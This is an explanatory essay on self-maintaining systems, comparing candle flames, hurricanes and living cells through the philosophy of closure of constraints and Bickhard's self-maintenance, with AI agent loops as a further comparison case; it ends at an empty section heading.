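# Self-maintaining flames, closed organisms and self-perpetuating AI agent loops

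## How flames, hurricanes, cells and agent loops keep going

A self-maintaining system helps to maintain the conditions it needs to continue. The heat of a candle flame turns more wax into fuel. A hurricane's winds speed up the evaporation that drives them. A living cell uses part of its food to rebuild the parts that process food. More recent candidates are programs that repeatedly call a language model (a system trained to continue text) and pass the output of each call into the next. These programs can run for hours or weeks with little human prompting. Is an AI process that keeps itself running in this way more like a flame or an organism?

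Philosophers who start from the same physics disagree about how much a flame differs from an organism. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and their co-authors hold that organisms differ in kind because they make a set of constraints that depend on one another. A constraint is something that shapes a process while staying unchanged by it for as long as that process takes. Mark Bickhard counts even a candle flame as self-maintaining.

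### Order that lasts only while something flows

An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Differences of temperature, pressure and composition inside it even out until it reaches equilibrium, and after that nothing changes on the large scale. An open system exchanges energy or matter, and a steady supply can keep it far from equilibrium for as long as the supply lasts. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, how evenly its energy and matter have spread out) never falls. An open system can still become more ordered if it passes enough entropy to its surroundings.

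The chemist Ilya Prigogine won the 1977 Nobel Prize for his theory of dissipative structures, the ordered patterns that appear under such conditions. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Order from Disorder Led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (1977), he chose the name to stress that they exist only together with their environment. They last only while energy or matter flows through them, unlike a salt crystal, which keeps its order in a sealed jar.

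A shallow layer of liquid on a hot plate is the usual first example. While the plate is only slightly warmer than the air above, heat passes upwards from molecule to molecule and the liquid stays still, because any warm patch that begins to rise soon loses its heat and momentum. Above a certain temperature difference, these losses are too small to stop the motion. Warm liquid rises, cools at the top, spreads sideways and sinks again, and the layer settles into regularly spaced hexagonal cells. In a thin layer with an open surface, differences in surface tension help to drive the motion. It is extremely unlikely that so many molecules would fall into such a pattern by chance, yet it appears reliably whenever the heating is strong enough and disappears when the heating stops.

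The pattern is also an attractor, a state or repeating pattern towards which a system tends from many starting points. If someone stirs the liquid while the plate is hot, cells form again, perhaps in different places. Not every attractor is a dissipative structure. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and once at rest it needs no supply of energy or matter. A system can also tend towards a pattern without helping to maintain it. Convection carries heat upwards faster than a still liquid would, so it tends to even out the temperature difference that drives it. The cells last because the plate keeps renewing that difference.

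### The candle flame

A candle flame helps supply its own fuel. A match first melts a little wax, turns it to vapour and makes the vapour hot enough to burn. From then on, the flame's own heat does this, and the match is no longer needed.

Heat from the flame melts the wax at the top of the candle. The wick draws the liquid upwards, and close to the flame it turns to vapour. The flame burns mostly this vapour, which breaks into smaller molecules that react with oxygen at the flame's edge to form carbon dioxide and water vapour. The reaction releases more heat, some of which melts more wax.

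Convection keeps the flame supplied with oxygen. The hot gases are lighter than the air around them, so they rise and carry the waste away, while fresh air flows in at the base. Under an upturned jar this exchange soon fails and the flame goes out. In an orbiting spacecraft, where hot gas does not rise, a candle flame shrinks to a dim, rounded ball that relies on the slow spread of oxygen through the air. On Earth the draught also cools the candle's outer edge, leaving a solid rim that holds the melted wax in a shallow cup beneath the wick.

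A candle can therefore settle into one of two states, burning or out. A light draught makes the flame flicker, but it recovers its shape. A hard breath separates the wax vapour from the heat, which breaks the cycle even though wax, wick and oxygen are all still present. For a moment afterwards, a trail of wax smoke rises from the wick, and a lit match held in it can relight the candle. If nobody blows it out, the flame lasts until it has used up the wax, which nothing in the candle replaces.

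### The hurricane as a heat engine

Tropical cyclones are rotating storms that draw their energy mainly from a warm ocean. In the Atlantic, they are called hurricanes when their winds reach about 33 metres per second. The feedback happens at the sea surface. Air near the water flows towards the low pressure at the storm's centre, circling faster as it gets closer. Fast wind raises waves and spray and speeds up evaporation into the passing air. LibreTexts, a library of open textbooks, describes tropical cyclones as creating their own fuel, whereas other violent thunderstorms depend on warm, humid air that already exists.

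Water evaporating from the sea carries heat into the air. When the damp air reaches the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud around the eye, it rises and cools. The vapour condenses into droplets and releases its heat, which keeps the core of the storm warmer than the air outside. *Tropical Cyclones* (Emanuel, 2003) illustrates this with a simple model in which the core is about 8 °C warmer at high altitude. Warm air is light, so the pressure at the surface falls and pulls in the surrounding air more strongly. The wind strengthens, and evaporation increases again.

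Condensation usually releases the heat, but a storm of this type can do without it. Emanuel, Velez-Pardo and Cronin (2023), in *The Surprising Roles of Turbulence in Tropical Cyclone Physics*, point to simulations of dry cyclones in which water never changes phase. The storm does need a flow of heat from the surface that its own wind speeds up.

Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, treats the mature storm as a heat engine. Engines of this kind take in heat at a high temperature, give off the remainder at a low one, and turn some of the difference into motion. Emanuel (2006), in *Hurricanes*, calls the storm an almost perfect example of the ideal version, the Carnot engine, and follows the air through four stages:

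- It spirals inwards over the sea at nearly constant temperature, expanding as the pressure drops and taking up heat, mostly through evaporation.
- It climbs the eyewall and cools by expansion, with little exchange of heat.
- High up and far from the centre, it loses the heat it gained from the sea by infrared radiation to space. Emanuel and his co-authors put the temperature there at usually below −70 °C.
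- It sinks back towards the surface and warms by compression.

The fourth stage completes the cycle only in idealised models, since in real storms the outflow joins other weather systems. Unlike a car engine, which does its work on the car, a hurricane does its work against friction, most of it in the lowest few hundred metres of air, where the wind's energy turns back into heat. Because this happens at the warm end of the hurricane's heat cycle, some of the waste heat re-enters the cycle.

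Two simple relations explain why the winds do not grow without limit. The heat that the storm draws from the sea rises in proportion to the wind speed, while the loss to friction rises with its cube. If the wind doubles, the uptake doubles and the loss grows eightfold. At some speed the gain and the loss match, and Emanuel's formula for that speed is

Vmax² ≈ (Ck / CD) × ((Ts − To) / To) × (k* − k)

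Ck and CD measure how readily heat and momentum pass between sea and air. Ts is the temperature of the sea surface and To is the temperature of the air flowing out at the top of the hurricane, both in kelvins. The last bracket is the heat content of air in contact with the sea minus that of the air just above, including the heat stored in water vapour. With a sea at 300 K (27 °C) and an outflow at 200 K (−73 °C), the middle factor is one half. An ordinary Carnot engine between the same temperatures would have an efficiency of one third, because its formula divides by the hot temperature instead of the cold one. The hurricane's factor is larger because the storm recycles the heat from friction.

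Simulated storms always spin up to this speed, Emanuel reports, which makes it an attractor for the model. He explains this with an equation for how the wind strengthens. One term is proportional to V(1 − V²), where V is the wind speed as a fraction of its maximum, so the term is positive below the maximum and negative above it. The adjustment typically takes about 15 hours. Few real storms reach this speed, partly because cold water comes up from below and dry air leaks into the core. The storm's own form limits this leak, he says, because the core is so wide and its rotation so stable that cloudy air and dry air hardly mix.

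Like a candle, a hurricane needs something to start it. In simulations of a typical tropical atmosphere, a weak disturbance fades, and only one beyond a certain size starts the feedback. Observers have found that real storms always grow out of an earlier disturbance, often a wave in the winds off Africa.

Hurricanes also need a warm sea. Emanuel gives the threshold as about 26 °C, a figure that goes back to work by Erik Palmén in 1948. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, gives a minimum of 27 °C down to a depth of about 46 metres. The threshold depends on the air as well as the water. According to Landsea (2004), *Why do tropical cyclones require 80°F (26.5°C) ocean temperatures to form?*, the tropical atmosphere is too stable for deep thunderclouds to develop when the sea is below about 26.5 °C.

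At the other extreme, the feedback can run away. Falling pressure raises the amount of heat that air can take from the sea, which strengthens the wind and lowers the pressure further. Under normal tropical conditions this loop contributes about 40 per cent of the maximum wind speed. If the sea reached 50 °C, as it might after an asteroid impact, friction at the surface could no longer balance the heat, and the formula would have no solution. Emanuel called the resulting storm a hypercane, and it exists only in simulations.

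Over land, a hurricane loses its supply of heat and moisture. NOAA attributes the rapid weakening to this loss and rules out friction as the cause. The ground is warm enough at first but can supply little heat. US CLIVAR, a climate research programme, describes its effective heat capacity on the time scale of a cyclone as vanishingly small. The storm still takes time to decay. Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) simulated four hurricanes over seas of different temperatures and cut off the moisture from below when each reached category 4. According to OIST's *Climate change causes landfalling hurricanes to stay stronger for longer*, the storms from warmer seas took longer to decay because they carried more moisture with them. When the researchers removed that moisture, sea temperature no longer affected the decay.

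A hurricane can also weaken itself while still over the ocean. Its winds stir the upper layer of the sea and mix it with colder water beneath, which can cool the surface by as much as 5 °C. Under average tropical conditions, a local drop of only 2.5 °C is enough to eliminate the difference between sea and air that powers the storm. The cooling beneath the core is nearer 1 °C, which still weakens the storm noticeably. Most storms survive this because they move on to water they have not yet stirred. Hurricane Nicole made a loop near Bermuda, which Lem, in a caption for NASA's Earth Observatory, links to both a patch of cool water and a temporary weakening. Hurricane Melissa crossed the Caribbean in 2025 at only 3 to 5 miles an hour but did not weaken in this way. Scientific American reported that the water there was at 30 °C or more down to 60 metres, so the mixing brought up water that was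 still warm.

### What a living cell also does

Like a flame or a hurricane, a cell is an open system far from equilibrium. It takes in nutrients, gives off heat and waste, and stops working if the flow stops. Biologists and philosophers are interested in how a cell differs in the machinery that the flow passes through.

Most chemical reactions in a cell would run far too slowly without enzymes, proteins that speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. Enzymes still wear out, some within minutes and others over days. The cell replaces them using ribosomes, large assemblies of protein and RNA that join amino acids into proteins, including the proteins of new ribosomes. Other enzymes make the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials together, and proteins set into it let nutrients in and waste out. If the membrane bursts, the enzymes drift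 apart and stop working, and the membrane itself goes unrepaired if the enzymes that supply it fail.

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) credit Immanuel Kant with the idea that the components of a living thing produce and maintain one another as well as the whole. Their example is the heart, whose contractions keep blood moving and so help maintain the body it belongs to. A burning candle makes no new wick, but its draught helps shape the cup that holds the melted wax, and a hurricane's rotation shields its core. Mossio and Bich acknowledge that writers disagree over whether such physical structures constrain themselves.

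### The parts of an agent loop

An agent loop is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, feeding its outputs and their results back as input. Usually, running the model does not change its weights, the numbers set by training, and the model keeps no record of one call when the next begins. All continuity comes from the context, the text the model receives with each call. The context contains the instructions, earlier outputs and the results of any actions, and it grows as the loop runs.

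Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, joins separate model calls into a loop. It sends the context to the model and receives text. If the text requests a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Every model can take only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the harness has to cut older material, summarise it, or move it into files that a later call can read. The harness also contains the rules for stopping. The loop may end when the model's output marks the task as finished, when the number of calls reaches a cap, or when a person intervenes.

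Some loops have a schedule and a budget as well. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Their platform, OpenClaw, has a "heartbeat" that starts a session at set intervals whether or not anyone has sent a message. At the start of each session, the harness inserts short text files that describe who the agent is and how it should act. The model's output can rewrite those files, so one session can change the starting point of the next. Each call draws on a fixed sum of money, and the researchers treat an empty account as the agent's death. Early in the run, a five-minute heartbeat caused dozens of calls every night at a few cents each, which used up most of the daily allowance on sessions where the agent started up and then went idle.

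An agent loop needs electricity, processor time and the money to pay for both. When these stop, the loop stops. The model's weights and saved files remain on disk, as a crystal keeps its form in a jar, and a new call can start from them months later.

Agent loops differ in what triggers the next model call. In a conversation loop, two or more models respond to one another's outputs, and the exchange can continue without a task or further human input. A retry loop begins when a step fails and the harness or the model tries it again. Each attempt may add an error message to the context or load to a service, which can contribute to the next failure. A persistent agent has a schedule, memory that outlasts any one session and often a budget, and it may spend part of its activity maintaining them. In *OpenLife*, the agents could eventually change the interval of their own heartbeat, but people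 created their accounts, repaired breakdowns and supplied the money.

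## The case that organisms differ in kind because they make their own constraints

Flames and hurricanes help keep themselves going, so self-maintenance alone cannot set organisms apart. Moreno, Mossio and their co-authors Maël Montévil and Leonardo Bich attribute the difference to how a system's constraints relate to one another. In a cell, constraints such as enzymes, ribosomes and the membrane help renew one another, which the group calls closure of constraints. They hold that organisms have this closure and that flames, hurricanes and Earth's water cycle do not.

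### Open to matter, closed in organisation

In 1967 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had trained as a biologist, described organisms as open systems whose organisation is closed, because their components keep rebuilding one another in a circle. Openness and closure are compatible because material passes through the organism while the pattern of mutual production stays. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) quotes him in translation as writing that the closure and the exchanges with the environment are "not on the same plane".

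A few years later the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela built a similar idea into their theory of autopoiesis, or self-making, which treats a living system as a network that produces its own components. Montévil and Mossio (2015) object in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that the theory doesn't specify which components form the circle or how the circle relates to the flow of energy and matter. Without those details, any loop in which one thing turns into the next might qualify.

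Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, borrowed two terms from Aristotle to describe how an enzyme turns substance A into substance B. He called A the material cause of B, because it supplies the matter, and the enzyme the efficient cause, because it brings the change about. The cell can take A from its food, but something has to make the enzyme. If a second catalyst makes it, something must make the second catalyst, and so on without end. Rosen's models, which he began to publish in 1958, stop this regress by having the network make its own catalysts. In *Life Itself* (1991) he defined organisms as material systems closed to efficient causation, meaning that they produce every efficient cause at work in them but get their material causes from outside.

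Rosen also argued that computable models cannot fully capture a system of this kind. Rubin and colleagues defend a version of that claim, but it remains in dispute. In *Constraints and Organisational Closure*, Moreno and Mossio (2015) cite a 2009 analysis by Mossio and others and a detailed 2010 reply by Cárdenas and colleagues. Closure of constraints does not depend on the answer, since none of its definitions refers to computability.

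### Work that builds its own constraints

Montévil and Mossio find Rosen's account too abstract. A biologist looking at a real cell may not know which things in it are the efficient causes. They found a more physical starting point in the work of Stuart Kauffman, another American theoretical biologist, who relied on the chemist Peter Atkins's definition of work as a constrained release of energy.

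Gas that burns in the open air spreads its heat in all directions. Inside a cylinder with a piston, the same gas can expand only one way, so it pushes the piston and does work. The cylinder and piston are constraints. In an ordinary engine, a factory makes the constraints, and the work is used for something else. Kauffman proposed that organisms use part of their work to make and repair the constraints that let them do work. He called this a work-constraint cycle. A cell does this when it uses energy from food to join amino acids into new enzymes, a reaction that would not run by itself.

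Mossio and Bich accept Kauffman's work-constraint cycle as a physical basis but think it doesn't fully describe an organism, because it leaves out how the constraints relate to one another. A system with a single constraint, maintained by its own work, would satisfy the cycle. Closure of constraints keeps Kauffman's link between energy and constraints and adds Rosen's requirement that the causes in the network produce one another.

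### What counts as a constraint

Montévil and Mossio divide what goes on in an organism into processes and constraints. Processes are changes that alter, consume or produce something, such as chemical reactions or the movement of oxygen. Their definition of a constraint starts from a process in which A becomes B, written A → B. Some further thing, C, is a constraint on that process at a time scale τ if and only if it meets two conditions:

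- **It makes a difference.** At τ, the process under the influence of C and the process without C are not symmetric as far as B is concerned.
- **The process conserves it.** At τ, all the aspects of C that contribute to this difference have a temporal symmetry with respect to the process, which means that they are the same after it as before.

A "symmetry" here, as in physics, is a change that leaves the relevant features of a thing the same. C has to affect what happens to A and B. Its presence alone is not enough, because adding any object to a scene changes the scene.

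An enzyme meets both conditions. It comes out of the reaction unchanged, and without it some reactions would take centuries to yield what a cell needs in moments. The vascular system does too. Blood vessels carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse through the body. Their layout does not change while oxygen travels from the lungs to the tissues.

Both examples hold only at the right time scale. At a shorter one, the enzyme changes as it binds to its target. At a longer one, the enzyme breaks down and the body grows new vessels. Something counts as a constraint only if it stays unchanged at the time scale τ at which it has its effect. A process can go on for longer than τ. A bacterium may digest milk sugar for as long as the sugar lasts, but the relevant τ is the time its enzyme needs to digest a given amount.

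Moreno and Mossio count a river's banks as constraints on its flow, even though the water erodes them, because they judge this at the timescale on which a particular body of water travels from one point to another downstream. The banks shift over the river's whole existence, but hardly at all during that time.

The same object may be a constraint on one process and an input to another. ATP, a molecule that carries energy around the cell, is an input to a reaction that breaks it down for its energy. But the cell uses energy from the breakdown of sugar to re-form ATP, so ATP is unchanged over the whole transfer of energy from sugar to that reaction. Montévil and Mossio therefore count it as a constraint on the transfer.

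The definition implies that constraints give neither energy nor matter to the processes they shape, because a constraint that gave up some of its own would be changed. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart is not a counterexample, even though it pushes the blood, because its energy source is distinct from the constraint. The energy comes from chemical fuel in the muscle cells, which the heartbeat uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which consists of the shape of its chambers, the contractile fibres in its cells and the tissue that conducts electrical signals. This architecture channels the chemical energy into movement and is almost unchanged after each beat.

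Constraints therefore rarely make anything possible that physics would otherwise forbid. An enzyme does not change the balance of atoms in a reaction, and the reaction could in principle happen without it. The philosopher Alicia Juarrero describes the constraints in organisms as generative, because they enable behaviour that could not occur without them. Montévil and Mossio reconcile the two descriptions by distinguishing time scales. Given unlimited time, a constraint only narrows down what would happen anyway, but it can determine whether something happens within an organism's lifetime.

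### How one constraint depends on another

Constraints wear out over longer periods, so something has to repair or replace them. Montévil and Mossio say that C1, a constraint at time scale τ1, depends on C2 if C2 constrains, at time scale τ2, a process that produces aspects of C1 that matter to its role at τ1 and would not appear without that process. C2 is then "generative" for C1.

Enzymes depend in this way on ribosomes and messenger RNA. A ribosome makes an enzyme by joining amino acids in the order set by a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene. The process uses up the amino acids but not the ribosome or the RNA, so both are constraints on it. The finished enzyme then becomes a constraint on some other reaction.

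This differs from one reaction depending on another. In a sequence of two enzymes, the first might make the substance that the second works on. If the first enzyme disappears, the second has nothing to work on but stays intact. The second reaction depends on the first, but neither enzyme depends on the other for its existence.

In the ribosome's case, the generative constraint works on the slower process, since building an enzyme takes longer than a single reaction the enzyme speeds up. A generative constraint can also work on the faster process. The body makes the enzyme alkaline phosphatase fairly quickly, and the enzyme then shapes the hardening of bone, which is much slower. The body has to supply the enzyme steadily throughout for the bone to harden properly.

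Montévil and Mossio also separate direct from indirect dependence. A constraint C1 depends directly on another constraint C2 if C2 acts on the last step at τ2 that contributes to at least one relevant aspect of C1. Messenger RNA directly affects how many copies of a protein the cell has. In complex cells, it affects the protein's final shape only indirectly, because other proteins act on the new chain afterwards. Montévil and Mossio argue that closure needs direct dependence, because organisms are so complex that they could hardly survive if their parts only loosely controlled one another's upkeep. They present this as a presumption and say they have not justified it theoretically.

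### Closure in a small cell

A set of constraints realises closure, on Montévil and Mossio's definition, if two things are true of every constraint in the set:

- it depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set;
- at least one other constraint in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly.

They call this overall closure. By "closure" they normally mean strict closure, which also requires that the set cannot be split into two closed sets. Without this requirement, two unconnected bacteria would count as a single closed system.

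Their abstract illustration has five constraints. C5 helps to maintain the others, but none of them maintains it. C1 is a product of the others but doesn't help to produce them. Only C2, C3 and C4 both depend on and help to produce other constraints, so only these three are closed. Such a loop must also mix fast and slow dependence, because if each constraint worked more slowly than the one it helped to make, the first would have to be slower than itself.

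A much simplified cell shows the same pattern in concrete form.

| Constraint | What it shapes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | Reactions that turn food into energy and building material | Ribosomes, which assemble them; DNA, which fixes the order of their amino acids; the membrane, which keeps the ingredients together |
| Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into proteins | Enzymes, which make their RNA and help to assemble them; DNA, the template for that RNA; the membrane |
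| Membrane | The passage of molecules in and out | Enzymes, which make its fatty molecules; ribosomes, which make its transport proteins |
| DNA | The order of the units in RNA | Enzymes, which copy and repair it |

Each constraint depends on at least one of the others, and at least one of the others depends on it. Removing any of them kills the cell, though at very different speeds. If the membrane bursts, the reactions stop almost at once. Losing the enzymes is nearly as bad, because the reactions that supply the cell's energy slow to almost nothing.

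A cell without ribosomes fails slowly. Its existing enzymes still break down food and make lipids for a while, but it cannot replace any that wear out, and eventually too few remain to repair the membrane or the DNA. This happens naturally in mature human red blood cells, which have lost their ribosomes and DNA and last about four months on the proteins they already have.

Cutting off the food, by contrast, leaves all four constraints intact and able to function at first, but the processes they shape run out of material. Even with closure, a cell depends on its surroundings for material and for constraints it did not make, such as the walls of the pond it lives in.

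The graph also shows that a set of constraints can meet the definition without being enough to keep a cell alive. If DNA is removed from the table, the remaining three constraints still satisfy both conditions, although a real cell without DNA will die. The definition requires each member to depend on at least one other, but it doesn't require the set to be able to maintain itself. Montévil and Mossio say that one should ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. The heart and lungs depend on each other, as Moreno and Mossio point out, but only the whole set of organs realises closure.

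Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism, and Montévil and Mossio call such a list a theoretical horizon. The claim that cells are closed therefore relies on a partial list. The loops already on that list are among the best established facts in biology, so new discoveries will probably enlarge the closed set rather than break it.

The boundaries between closed systems are less certain. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The members depend on one another, yet intuitively each remains a separate organism. They suggest that the group lacks strict closure because its members depend on hunting only indirectly, since other processes come between the catch and the upkeep of anyone's body. They concede that this needs a finer description than they give. Their argument depends heavily on the requirement of direct dependence, which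 is the part of the definition they have defended least.

### Water cycles and thermostats

Mossio and Bich accept that the parts of an organism fall apart without the whole, unlike the parts of a rock or a dismantled computer. They think this is not enough for closure, because the same holds for the water cycle. Clouds give rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water evaporating from the lakes forms new clouds. None of these would last long without the others. The philosopher Georg Toepfer concluded that the water cycle, like an organism, exists partly because of its own effects.

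Mossio and Bich reject the comparison with the water cycle because its stages turn into one another rather than constrain one another. On their account, a constraint must survive the process it shapes, but a cloud is used up when it becomes rain. The constraints on the cycle come from outside it. For instance, the slope of the ground determines where a river runs, and the water cycle did not make the slope.

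Rivers cut their own beds, so the water cycle does affect its constraints. Mossio and Bich grant this, but they apply a stricter test, which is whether a system's existence depends on what it does to its constraints. They argue that the water cycle fails because it would exist even if rivers left their beds unchanged, whereas a cell would die if it stopped renewing its enzymes and membrane. Their conclusion covers only the movement of water. They leave open whether ecosystems, or large systems of climate regulation that include living things, might be closed.

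Feedback is a different kind of circular process. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Living bodies have many such mechanisms. In 1929 the physiologist Walter Cannon called their ability to hold internal conditions steady homeostasis, and from the 1940s cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, described it mathematically in terms of feedback loops.

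Mossio and Bich object that feedback stabilises a system whose parts already exist. Heating a room does not build or repair the thermostat. The loop also has the same form whether a householder chose a target of 20 °C or an animal would die outside the target range. Cybernetics defined the goal in both cases as the range within which the mechanism keeps some variable. The nerves and muscles that keep an animal warm do belong to a closed set, but this is because the animal makes them and needs them, not because they form a feedback loop.

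Closure does not require feedback in this sense. Montévil and Mossio mention neither a target nor the correction of errors in their four definitions, and they leave regulation, by which an organism changes how it works when its survival is threatened, for separate treatment. But Rubin and colleagues list feedback loops, recursive algorithms, self-organisation and biochemical cycles among the things that writers often mistake for closure.

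### One constraint at most

Flames, hurricanes and convection cells are harder to distinguish from organisms than the water cycle is, because their patterns seem to affect the matter that forms them. Once convection cells have formed in a heated liquid, the direction in which a molecule turns depends on which cell it is in. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, add that the cells draw surrounding molecules into their motion, and regard the pattern as a constraint that helps maintain the conditions for its own existence.

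Mossio and Bich report that Prigogine, Bickhard and the Basque philosopher Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo think dissipative structures contribute to their own maintenance. Others, including the physicists Philip Anderson and Daniel Stein, deny this. On the sceptical view, the heat and the container are enough to determine what the liquid does, so the attractor describes where the motion tends but does not influence it.

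Mossio and Bich's verdict holds whether dissipative structures make none of their own constraints, as the sceptics think, or one, as Prigogine and others think. That one would be the large-scale pattern itself, which persists by acting on its own surroundings. Closure requires every constraint in a set to depend on another constraint in that set, so a single constraint cannot realise it.

Mossio and Bich call a system teleological, or directed towards an end, if the effects of its activity help to bring about the conditions for its own existence. This requires no foresight. An animal must keep its blood moving or cease to exist, and they think this is enough to give it a goal and a norm. But if a flame's pattern really does help to maintain the flame, then by the same reasoning the flame has a goal too, a consequence they accept. Having goals in this minimal sense would no longer separate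 organisms from fires. On their account, the remaining difference would be that flames have no organisation, meaning a division of labour among constraints that depend on one another.

### Why functions need differentiation

The division of labour matters most when biologists say what a part is for. Saying that the heart's function is to pump blood partly explains why animals have hearts, and also sets a standard by which a heart can fail. Philosophers have usually accounted for both the explanation and the standard in one of two ways. Selected-effect theories identify a trait's function with the past effects that led natural selection to favour it. Other theories look only at what the trait now contributes to some ability of the system.

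Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, find both unsatisfactory. If function lies wholly in the past, it tells us nothing about what the trait does for the animal now. If any present contribution will do, it becomes hard to tell functions from accidents, or to stop short of giving functions to the parts of systems that nobody thinks have them. Their proposal is that a trait T has a function in a self-maintaining system S if and only if it meets three conditions:

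- T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S.
- The organisation of S exerts constraints under which the production and maintenance of T take place.
- S is organisationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct, localisable structures which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart fits all three. It keeps blood moving, the body builds and feeds it, and the body also makes lungs, kidneys and many other parts that help in different ways. Because the heart's effects help to explain why it is still there, the account explains why animals have hearts without relying only on evolutionary history.

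A candle flame shows why the third condition is included. In 2009 these authors used "closure" for any circular relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale events that produce it, a looser sense than the group used later. A flame has closure in that sense, but they still denied that its parts have functions. A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to a single pattern, and that pattern keeps the wax melting and the air flowing. To give a part a function, one has to be able to say what it contributes that the others don't, and the parts of a flame have no distinct contributions.

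Mossio and colleagues distinguish differentiation from material complexity, the variety of a system's ingredients. Some self-sustaining chemical networks contain many different substances but produce no separate structures with separate jobs. A cell produces such structures, including its membrane and its DNA. The later definition of closure covers much of the requirement for differentiation, since it already involves several constraints that depend on one another.

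A flame melts wax, keeps the gas hot and draws in air, but the 2009 account treats these as several effects of one structure, whereas a cell has several structures, each with one or more effects. Critics question whether this is the only reasonable way to count. The account also appeals to ordinary usage, in which we do not ascribe functions to the parts of such simple systems. This is weak support by itself, because habit alone may explain why people do not speak of functions in flames.

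The account is more persuasive when it separates cases that the other theories treat alike. Oxygen, food and gravity all help keep an animal alive, but they have no functions in it because the animal does not make them. A heart that stops pumping properly is defective because it still owes its existence to the body but fails to help keep the body alive. A person cannot live without blood circulation but can live without sight, by finding other ways to get food and move around. Eyes still have a function because a sighted person's way of life depends on them.

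Reproduction is a difficult case for this account. Ovaries and testes do not keep alive the individual they belong to, and the offspring's body did not make its parent's organs. Mossio and colleagues accept that on their account these organs have no function for the individual. They propose that the organs have a function in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a lineage of organisms across generations, but admit that no one has yet worked out a theory of such systems. The older selected-effect theories do not have this difficulty.

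### In what sense a difference in kind

A sceptic may accept all these definitions and still ask why closure is more than a complicated arrangement of ordinary physics. Part of the group's answer is that processes and constraints are different kinds of cause. A reaction consumes its inputs, and we can trace its energy and matter from start to finish. A constraint shapes a process without passing energy or matter to it, so an account of those flows leaves out the constraint's contribution. Montévil and Mossio argue that without constraints, a cell would be a collection of unconnected reactions. Those reactions could coordinate in theory, but this would be virtually impossible within any biologically relevant time.

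The philosopher Jaegwon Kim posed a general problem for claims of this sort. If a whole's parts and their relations fix its properties, then the parts seem to account for all of its effects, and the whole adds nothing. In their 2013 paper, Mossio and colleagues agree that a whole has no powers beyond those of its parts as they are actually arranged, but they hold that it has powers the same parts would lack if they were separate. For example, fatty molecules can hold a cell together when they form a membrane, but not when they are scattered through a lake. Mossio and colleagues also see no need to suppose that an organism as a whole acts on its own parts.

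This defence makes the claim modest enough to believe, but it does not single out organisms. A wheel can roll and its scattered atoms cannot, so a wheel has new powers in the same sense. Organisms could differ in kind from wheels and flames only if their constraints produce one another. This difference would be structural. How many of its own constraints a system makes is a matter of degree, but Montévil and Mossio think that whether those constraints form a closed set is in principle a yes-or-no question.

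A flame or a convection cell is simple enough to appear by itself wherever the conditions are right. Moreno and Mossio also argue that systems as complex as organisms cannot do this, because their complexity has to accumulate over many generations. Since life had a beginning, there were presumably intermediate systems, and Mossio and Bich speak of complex chemical networks "at the edge" of the biological domain.

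Montévil and Mossio state that every organism realises closure but that a closed system need not be an organism. The individual cells of an animal, for instance, are closed systems inside a larger one. In 2014 Mossio and Bich knew of no clear example of a closed chemical network outside biology, apart from theoretical and computational models. They expected that any real one would have to be so chemically complex that it would count as living, or nearly so. That prediction concerns what chemistry can produce. The definitions of closure refer only to processes, constraints, time scales and dependence, so a system with no chemistry of its own could in principle meet them.

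## The case that flames already maintain themselves

A flame that produces at most one constraint falls short of closure. Some philosophers accept this but still place flames on the same scale as organisms, only far lower. A system belongs on this scale if its own effects help to keep it going, as a burning candle's do. On this view, an organism differs from a flame in how it maintains itself and in how much it can cope with.

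### A flame compared with a pumped chemical bath

In *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, contrasts two kinds of systems far from equilibrium. Chemists often study such systems in a bath of reacting liquids, which needs reservoirs and pumps to supply it and sometimes a stirrer. The pumps run whether or not a pattern forms in the bath. A candle flame's own heat and draught keep it supplied with fuel and oxygen, so Bickhard calls it "self-maintenant".

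He doesn't claim that the flame is self-sufficient. Someone made the candle, and the flame depends on the air around it as much as the bath depends on its reservoirs. But if the flame's heat stops reaching the wax, its fuel supply stops too, so the flame helps keep itself going.

Bickhard bases a theory of function on self-maintenance. A thing has a function for a system if it helps keep that system far from equilibrium. A heart has the function of pumping blood, since this keeps the animal alive, but the sound of its beat has no function. Functions are relative to a system, so a parasite's organs can be functional for the parasite and harmful to its host.

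He rejects theories that base function on evolutionary history. If a laboratory assembled a molecule-for-molecule copy of a natural animal, those theories would imply that the copy's heart had no function because the copy had no ancestors, even though the heart would pump blood and keep it alive just as well. He argues that the past can affect the present only through the state it has left behind, so a function that consisted purely in history would have no effects of its own. In his account, whether a system stays far from equilibrium makes a physical difference, and he uses this difference to say whether a part is working well or badly.

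Bickhard adds that parts have functions only in systems more complex than a candle flame. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno also deny functions to the parts of a flame, but they disagree with Bickhard about the next important step beyond it. Moreno's group thinks this step is a set of constraints that depend on one another, while Bickhard thinks it is a system's ability to change how it maintains itself.

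### What a bacterium can do that a flame cannot

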